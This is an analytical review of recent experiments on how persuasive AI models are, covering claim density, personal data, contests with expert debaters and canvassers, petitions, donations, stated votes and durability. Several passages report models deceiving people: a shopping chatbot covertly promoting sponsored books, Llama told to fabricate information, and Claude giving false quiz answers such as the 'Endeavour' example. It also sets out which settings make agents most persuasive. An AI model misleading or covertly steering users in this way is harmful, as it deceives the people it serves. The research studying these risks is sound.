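R² is the proportion of the variance in final opinions that a forecast accounts for. Adding the experimental condition to the forecast raises R², and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of that increase overall and 75 per cent among the commercial models. The increase is small because a person's final opinion depends mostly on the opening one. With invented numbers, if the opening opinion explains 60 per cent of the variance and adding the full condition raises this to 61 per cent, then the number of claims accounts for 44 per cent of the increase if adding it instead raises the figure to 60.44 per cent.

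Two further findings fit the proposal. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the studies, made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information strategy and fewer than ten with the other strategies. The information strategy also increased this release's persuasive effect more than it increased the older release's. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned followed a similar pattern to the claim counts, though people may report learning more because they have just changed their minds.

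### Why the correlation doesn't prove the cause

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned strategies at random, so they can say that the information strategy caused both more claims and more persuasion. They did not assign the number of claims at random. The information strategy also included instructions to open with the strongest evidence, explain complex points through analogies, cite particular studies and correct misconceptions. Any of these could persuade a listener regardless of the number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the studies, therefore makes a stronger causal claim than the experiments support when it says that information density "drives persuasion".

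Study 3 contains a fairly direct counterexample. The models made almost three times as many claims under the norms strategy as under the basic instruction, yet they persuaded people 0.9 points less. The free mix did 2.8 points better than the norms strategy with only slightly more claims. A claim that 60 per cent of people in the listener's town support a policy is as checkable as a claim about the policy's cost, and each counts as one claim, but the first may give her much less reason to change her mind.

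The gain per claim also varies a good deal. The table below compares the information strategy with the basic instruction in each set of conversations.

| Conversations | Additional claims | Additional persuasion (points) | Points per additional claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 6.5 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Study 1, second conversation | 6.4 | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| Study 2 | 5.7 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
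| Study 3 | 17.5 | 2.81 | 0.16 |

In Study 3, the information strategy added almost three times as many claims as in the second conversation of Study 1, but the gain was about the same. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims should have produced a gain of more than five points. Perhaps more facts help only until there are too many to take in. Or perhaps the gains came from well-supported arguments rather than the number of claims, and newer models put more figures into each argument.

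The reward model's gains are also hard to explain by the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that best-of-12 selection increased both the Llama models' persuasiveness and the number of claims they made. But it added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the 2.32 points that selection added. The reward model must have chosen replies mostly for other qualities, which could include better claims.

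A cleaner test would keep the strategy and the argument the same and vary only the number of supporting facts, preferably in messages of equal length. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to think that substantive information helps these models persuade, but much less safe to predict an agent's influence from the number of claims it makes. Whether the number of claims itself matters may be unimportant to an operator, since the information strategy works whatever the reason, but it is important to anyone hoping to make agents less persuasive by limiting their claims.

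### How much personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the persuader personal data in about half of the conversations, again at random. In Study 1, they added the participant's opening rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In Study 2, they also fine-tuned the Llama models on conversations that included this data. In Studies 2 and 3, they gave the reward model a fuller profile, including age, gender, education, party, ideology, political knowledge and trust in AI, so it could choose the draft best suited to that person.

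Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. None of the eleven estimates reached one point. The two highest, 0.94 and 0.89, came from Llama models whose replies were chosen by a personalised reward model, while Llama models without selection gained 0.25 and 0.02. The commercial models in Study 3 showed the reverse, gaining 0.35 with selection and 0.77 without. These differences are probably noise, so they don't establish whether personal data is more useful for choosing among drafts or for writing them.

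The gain could be small because personal data helps only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments. Suppose argument A would move half of the listeners by 9 points and the other half by 8, and argument B would do the opposite. An agent that uses A on everyone moves them by 8.5 points on average. An agent that always knows which argument suits the listener moves them by 9, a gain of half a point. If the two arguments moved people by 12 and 5 points instead, the gain would be 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people respond to political messages in much the same way.

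A profile is also less useful in a conversation, because people say what they think. By the third turn, even an agent that started with no data has probably heard the listener's main objection. The data in Study 1 was this kind of information, so most of its benefit may have come from the agent having it one or two turns earlier.

Earlier experiments with written messages had produced conflicting results on personalization. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven sub-studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no such advantage when a model tailored political messages to readers' demographic attributes. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024),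 they agreed that their result did not settle the matter, since they had tested one model and one way of instructing it.

### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

People most often contrast these small effects with the results of an experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific for short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5. The website then assigned them a side to argue, regardless of their own opinion, and they exchanged an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion with an anonymous opponent over ten minutes. Afterwards they rated the proposition again.

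The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates of each kind, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Topics were sorted into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made twelve conditions of 50 debates each.

Salvi and colleagues measured the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side, and compared every condition with debates between two people who had no personal data:

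| Opponent | Change in odds compared with a human without data | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of agreement means a smaller percentage increase in the share of people who agree. If 40 per cent of people agreed with their opponent after debating a human, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, or 55 per cent agreeing. Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 per cent of the time. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

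The table shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat ordinary human opponents. It doesn't show that the data caused this, because GPT-4 without the data may also have been better than the humans. Testing the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the plain version, but this result came from a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected it in *Author Correction*. Personal data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent and P = 0.07. They now say that this comparison can't establish an advantage for personalisation. Many accounts written before the correction will still attribute GPT-4's advantage over humans to the data.

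### Whether the two results conflict

After the correction, much of the disagreement disappears. The estimate of 48.7 per cent is still large, and a P value of 0.07 doesn't mean that personal data had no effect. But the interval is wide enough to include an effect as small as the British one. In a simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a human without data did, or 9 per cent of the scale's length. If the gain over plain GPT-4 converts at the same rate, it is about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 12. The conversion is rough, but 0.43 is well inside that interval.

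The confidence interval is wide because the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 rests on only 300 debates, 150 with personal data and 150 without. The British estimate rests on more than 91,000 conversations. With a standard deviation of 15 points between individuals, a study would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. An experiment with 150 in each group would usually miss a gain of that size, and any statistically significant result would greatly overstate it.

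The comparison group also made the American result look bigger. The figure of 81.2 per cent combines any gain GPT-4 got from personal data with any advantage it already had over the humans, who were not experienced debaters and had been told which side to argue. Human opponents with personal data had to read and use the profile within the same time limits, which may be why the data didn't help them.

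The task could still have produced a real difference. Participants in the American experiment argued an assigned side, so their messages revealed less about their own views than an ordinary conversation would. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. An opponent with three short turns and few clues about the listener has to guess which argument to use, and a profile may improve that guess. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's texts with and without personal data, and suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. An agent with seven longer turns can raise most of the issues and see which interest the listener.

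Arguing a side also seems to have affected people's opinions. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. The experiment therefore partly measured whether an opponent could overcome the effect of arguing the opposite side, which the British participants didn't have to do.

For political conversations of several minutes, the British estimate is the better guide, and it implies that collecting basic personal data increases persuasion much less than writing good instructions does. But Hackenburg and colleagues used data that people reported in a survey, and an operator with months of someone's messages would know things that a questionnaire doesn't ask about.

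### Combining the best settings

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an agent combining the best model, strategy, selection method and personal data would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who disagreed with the position at the start, the estimates are 26.1 and 15.2, partly because those people have more room to move on the scale.

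Nobody ran a separate experiment with an agent built to these specifications. The researchers trained a random forest to predict opinion change from a conversation's settings, and used it to select the 500 conversations in their data with the highest predicted persuasiveness. They then calculated how far those participants had moved compared with the control group. The prediction for each conversation came from training data that excluded it, so a conversation couldn't be selected just because it had happened to go well. But 500 conversations is a small sample by the standards of these studies. With a standard deviation of 15 points, chance alone could shift the average by 1.3 points in either direction.

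Adding up the separate results gives about the same answer. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o, with selection, moved opinion by 12.7 points on average across the eight strategies. The information strategy did 3.0 points better than the average strategy in Study 3. Half of the conversations already used personal data, so using it in all of them would add about 0.2, for a total of 15.9. The two calculations aren't independent, because they draw on many of the same conversations, but the match suggests that the settings' effects roughly add rather than multiply. In this sum, nearly all of the gain comes from the choice of model, with selection, and the instruction to give information.

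The estimate of 15.9 points covers only the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues varied, so it is not an upper limit. Neither they nor Salvi and colleagues varied web search, memory of earlier sessions, the use of a spoken voice or the number of agents addressing one person, so their results don't show what these features would add. Other researchers may have tested them.

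## Contests with human persuaders and real decisions

GPT-4's human opponents in the American debates were ordinary survey participants with no training in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited stronger persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and offered them bonuses for doing well. They also tested how much more persuasive an agent becomes by writing long replies instantly, a design feature that the earlier British studies did not vary. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured decisions as well as opinions. They recorded whether people who had talked with a model signed a petition, gave money, changed their stated vote or chose a sponsored book.

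### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. A website then randomly paired each listener with a human persuader or a model, without revealing which, and the listener rated the proposal again after the conversation. The median conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers told the models to lead with facts and evidence, the best of the eight strategies in the earlier British studies.

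| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
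| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters also chose the proposals that all the groups argued for. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best four in each of these three groups won between £250 and £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned about £8 per conversation, and more if their effect came closer to the AI's.

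The leads in the table use the AI's average effect across all three studies, about 12.9 points. Random assignment took place within each study, so it is cleaner to compare the debaters only with the models they competed against in Study 1, which raises the AI's lead from 4.6 points to 6.0. For the canvassers, who took part in Study 3, the average may overstate the AI's lead. The AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two studies, so it seems to have done less well in the third.

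Among listeners who opposed the proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the human's group. No individual human clearly did better than the AI. The individual estimates are rough, because most of the laypeople and debaters had only 8 to 25 conversations each, but persuaders within a group seem to have differed so little that one better than the AI would be very rare. The humans could use any approach. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

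All of this comes from typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers usually meet people in person, and a friend or family doctor might persuade someone whom neither a debater nor a model could. The website blocked pasting and prevented the human persuaders from typing while the listener wrote, so they couldn't use prepared answers as a campaign's staff might. The listeners were paid volunteers, many of whom took part several times. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last conversations were on 13 May 2026, so the study covers no model released since then.

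### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In Study 2, the researchers tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point, and it let them practise against the AI. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

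The second approach was to limit the AI. In Study 1, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In Study 2, some listeners therefore talked with a constrained AI that replied after about 92 seconds and at about the length of a debater's message. A delay is easy to program, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day:

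requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, and M is the constrained AI's average length so far. If the target is 51 words and the first 40 per cent of conversations averaged 60 words, the instructions set the length at (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words from then on.

| Persuader in Study 2 | Words per reply | Delay (seconds) | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the unconstrained AI |
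|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 1,900 | about 37 | (baseline) |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 350 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 280 | about 5 | −4.1 |

Words per conversation equal words per reply multiplied by the number of turns. The debaters' claim count can be calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent.

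With these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), more than best-of-12 selection added to the Llama models and about ten times what personal data added. An operator gets this advantage without extra effort, because models write long replies quickly by default.

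The constrained AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about twice as far as the random laypeople in Study 1. If that comparison across studies is fair, length and speed can explain the AI's lead over the best human persuaders but only part of its lead over ordinary people.

### Length, speed and claims

Study 2 provides stronger evidence about fact-checkable claims than the correlation in the earlier British studies, because the researchers randomly assigned listeners to the constrained or the unconstrained AI, and both AIs used the information strategy. The limits on length and speed therefore caused the 4.2-point loss. Hackenburg and colleagues think the limits did this by reducing the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

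Listeners' ratings of their partners support this. The constrained AI scored about 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much listeners felt they had learned, but only six or seven points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well listeners felt understood. These ratings are weak evidence, though, because a listener who was less persuaded for any reason would probably think less of the arguments. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups.

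But the experiment can't separate the effect of claims from that of length or speed, because all three changed together. Listeners who talked with the unconstrained AI had about 1,900 words to read, which takes eight or nine minutes. Those with the constrained AI had about 350 words to read and spent nearly ten minutes waiting for replies. Their attention may have drifted while they waited, or they may have had time to think of objections. Longer replies also leave room to explain an argument properly or to answer a second objection, which can persuade people without adding checkable facts.

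The number of claims alone does not easily explain why the constrained AI tied with the coached debaters. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so if the added claims caused the whole 4.2-point gain, each doubling added about 2.6 points. The constrained AI made about two and a half times as many claims as the debaters, so at that rate it should have beaten them by more than three points, but the interval around the tie rules out a lead that large. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, or with the rest of what they wrote.

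A regression in the study gave similar results. After adjustment for the number of claims, human persuaders did 1.4 points better than the AI (−0.1 to 3.0) when the constrained AI was included, and 0.9 points worse (−3.0 to 1.1) when it was excluded. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the change of sign means the constrained AI persuaded less than its number of claims would predict.

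Testing two more versions of the AI, one that sends 300 words after a 90-second delay and one that sends 50 words immediately, would help separate the effects of message length and reply speed. For now, a company that wants a less persuasive agent has better evidence for limiting length and speed together than for limiting claims.

### Debates before an audience

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found a much closer contest. They entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 six-turn, Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Even if all 500 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be more than four points, so the model may have been slightly better or slightly worse than its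 opponents. Raters generally scored it higher for clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

The difference is partly due to the model, since Llama 3.1 405B moved opinion by 7.6 points in the earlier British studies, much less than the newer models did against the expert persuaders. The task also differed. In a private conversation, the agent can respond to the listener's own objections, and nobody else corrects it. In a formal debate, a skilled opponent answers its claims in front of the people it has to convince, so making many claims may help less. The raters' opinions still tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether a human or the model had argued it. Neither result therefore predicts the other, and an even record in debates is compatible with a clear lead in one-to-one persuasion.

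### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had models try to persuade most of them to sign a real petition, such as one against nuclear weapons or the mistreatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points relative to a control group in the first experiment, and by 19.7 in the second.

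The best instructions for changing opinions were not the best for getting signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. The increases in signing were nearly equal, at 12 and 13 points. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the same information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures:

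| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Make a concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give information about the issue | 16.2 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing. The coefficient was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, both figures are very imprecise. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, and almost anything in the second. The results for the information strategy are better evidence that the two effects differ, because it had an advantage on opinion in both experiments but no advantage on signing in either.

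The researchers suggest that the models persuaded one group and mobilised another. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from supporters. Supporters have little room to move on an opinion scale, and facts about the issue would do little for them, but they may still need a push to sign.

This limits what an operator who wants people to act can learn from the experiments on opinion. For example, the earlier British studies did not measure whether reward-model selection or fine-tuning would increase signatures.

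Hackenburg and colleagues had these results in mind when they chose the AI's instructions for a fundraising contest with professional canvassers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a single donation achieves. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

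Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

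Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fundraising. The experiment also had no slow version of the AI. The AI's lead could come from length and speed, as it seems to in the contest with the debaters, or from instructions that the canvassers didn't have.

### Stated votes

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested models that campaigned for a candidate in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They asked participants before and after the conversation whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked with a model supporting the candidate with people who talked with a model supporting the main rival. For Canada and Poland, it shows the results with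 the standard instructions.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

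Each figure combines what one model gained for the candidate with what the other took away, so the effect of a single conversation is smaller. In the United States, stated votes for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the model that supported her, and those for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the model that supported him. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare the results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one point. They also report shifts of ten points or more in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Perhaps American voters had firmer views about Harris and Trump than about a ballot question that few of them had considered.

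These are stated voting intentions, and some people who change theirs will change back or not vote. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign might not tell voters this.

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also instructed some models to avoid facts and evidence. This tests the effect of information more directly than counting claims does, and the results were mixed. Stated votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the standard pro-Poilievre model, but by only 2.5 points when that model avoided facts. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the difference between the instructions was not statistically significant. Banning facts also changes the rest of the conversation, since the model has to say something else instead.

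### Choosing a sponsored book

Shopping agents produced much larger shifts. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people unaffected by sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards, on average, with those who noticed no bias scored as zero.

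| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

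Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot added only 4.4 points, which could be chance, while telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books added another 34.4. All five models gave similar results, so an operator wouldn't need special training or a particular model to get this effect.

A chatbot that hides its sponsorship deceives people by seeming impartial. Yet the warning and labels reduced its success by only 5.7 points. The true reduction could be anywhere from close to zero to 12 points, but either way the chatbot kept most of its influence. Telling it to hide its persuasion made it much less effective, because it praised the sponsored books less and described the others more fully. This covert chatbot still did much better than the neutral one.

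Salvi and colleagues also analysed which tactics predicted success. The two strongest predictors were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly and briefly, followed by personalising the recommendation. The models chose their tactics during the conversation, so the analysis doesn't show that the tactics caused the book choices.

It was probably easy to change people's choices in this setting. The chatbot's search returned five books that fitted the request, and one of these, picked at random, was sponsored, so readers gave up little by choosing it. They also spent no money. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and only 30 to 39 per cent kept the book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Salvi and colleagues point out that the rates were similar in every group and conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. But most people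 in every group preferred the dollar, so few can have cared much about the book they chose. When participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5 per cent gave up a book they had meant to keep. The experiment had no human bookseller, so it doesn't show whether a good one would have done as well.

### Opinions and donations months later

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. They used a regression in which t₀, t₁ and t₂ are a person's preference before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up:

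t₂ − t₀ = b₀ + b₁(t₁ − t₀) + b₂t₀

The estimate of b₁ was 0.34, so people who had moved by ten points straight after the conversation were still about 3.4 points from where they started. However, b₁ doesn't compare the randomly assigned groups. If a conversation with either model made some people reconsider and settle on a new view, b₁ would be positive even if the two groups ended up the same on average. A direct comparison of the groups put the remaining effect at 26 per cent of the original, but this wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reply that the direct test would often miss a real effect, and their simulations support this. A lasting effect on preferences is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 0.34 estimate suggests.

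In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a longer follow-up to the contest with expert persuaders. They asked listeners from the first three studies to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 did, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI's lead shrank to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as listeners saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

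About 36 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month in the earlier British studies, compared with 14 per cent after a median of ten months in this study. An effect that shrank by 64 per cent every month would be almost gone after ten months. If the results are comparable, most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

The researchers tested donations again about four and a half months later by giving listeners a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people gave. A charity still keeps the first donation, but a political campaign needs its effect to last until election day. A campaign could have an agent contact voters again closer to the vote, though the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

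## Whether false claims make a persuader stronger

In the British political studies, the models and instructions that persuaded people best also tended to produce more false claims, but the false claims may not be why they persuaded better. A model that makes 25 claims instead of 10 will make more false ones, but also more true ones, which could explain the difference. Experiments in which researchers told models to lie, or forbade them to, give better evidence. Some also recorded whether listeners noticed the lies.

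### Accuracy under the most persuasive settings

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of every claim in the study's conversations. Claims scored 77 out of 100 on average, and the 81 per cent that scored above 50 were counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to cover the whole range of accuracy, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

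| Change | Accurate claims (points) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12 selection, Llama models | −2.22 | +2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, Llama models | +4.89 | +0.26 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 release | −12.53 | +3.50 |

The information strategy, the most persuasive of the eight, also reduced accuracy. With it, 62 per cent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in Study 2 and from 82 to 72 per cent in Study 3. The March 2025 GPT-4o also made far more claims with this strategy. A typical conversation contained about nine false claims and sixteen true ones, up from about two false and eight true. The gain in persuasion could therefore have come from the true claims or the false ones.

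More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the open models trained identically for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate without clearly changing their persuasiveness. Commercial models varied a good deal in accuracy. In Study 2, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model. The rate for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower.

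An operator who cares only about persuasion would still spread more false claims. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or six to seven false claims per conversation. Across all conversations, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 per cent were inaccurate, or about one false claim per conversation.

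### A model told to fabricate

In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehood helps by comparing Llama 3.1 405B told to use fabricated information with the same model using the ordinary information strategy. Fabrication raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, but the persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that chance could explain (p = .157). The researchers take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive settings rather than the reason they work.

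The evidence is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.51 percentage points. If a conversation contains ten claims, that is one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if a false claim moved listeners a full point more than a true one, which would be a lot when each additional claim went with a gain of only 0.30 points, the instruction would have added only a quarter of a point. The experiment could not have ruled out an effect that small, since the p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about −1.7 to 0.3. It does show that an operator gains little by giving this model this instruction. The model may have ignored it, or the ordinary information strategy may already have produced so many errors that there was little to add.

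Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their experimental conditions in a regression:

average opinion change = a + b × (total claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Because the total is held fixed, c measures what happens when a false claim replaces a true one. The estimate of c was not significantly above zero in any of the studies. If c is zero, false claims persuade as well as true ones, so a speaker who runs out of true claims can still gain by adding false ones.

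The later contest with expert persuaders also suggests that false claims help persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. If false claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. However, there were only 13 groups, and nobody randomly assigned the claims.

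British policy proposals usually have real arguments on both sides, so a model arguing about them seldom needs to make things up. Lying probably matters more when the truth favours one side.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with answers they could check. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with another participant, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been assigned to promote.

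For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one, so nearly every quiz taker got both honest and dishonest advice from the same partner. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help. Claude's instructions described the task as a game that everyone had agreed to, allowed it to lie and told it to always pretend to be helping. For example, when asked to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, Claude told one quiz taker that the ship was the *Endeavour* and that people get confused because Darwin wrote about beagles.

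| Persuader | Steered towards | Followed the persuader | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 70.2% |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

When the persuaders were honest, Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone, and humans raised it by 7.8. When they were dishonest, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, and humans lowered it by 7.8. Quiz takers still rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them.

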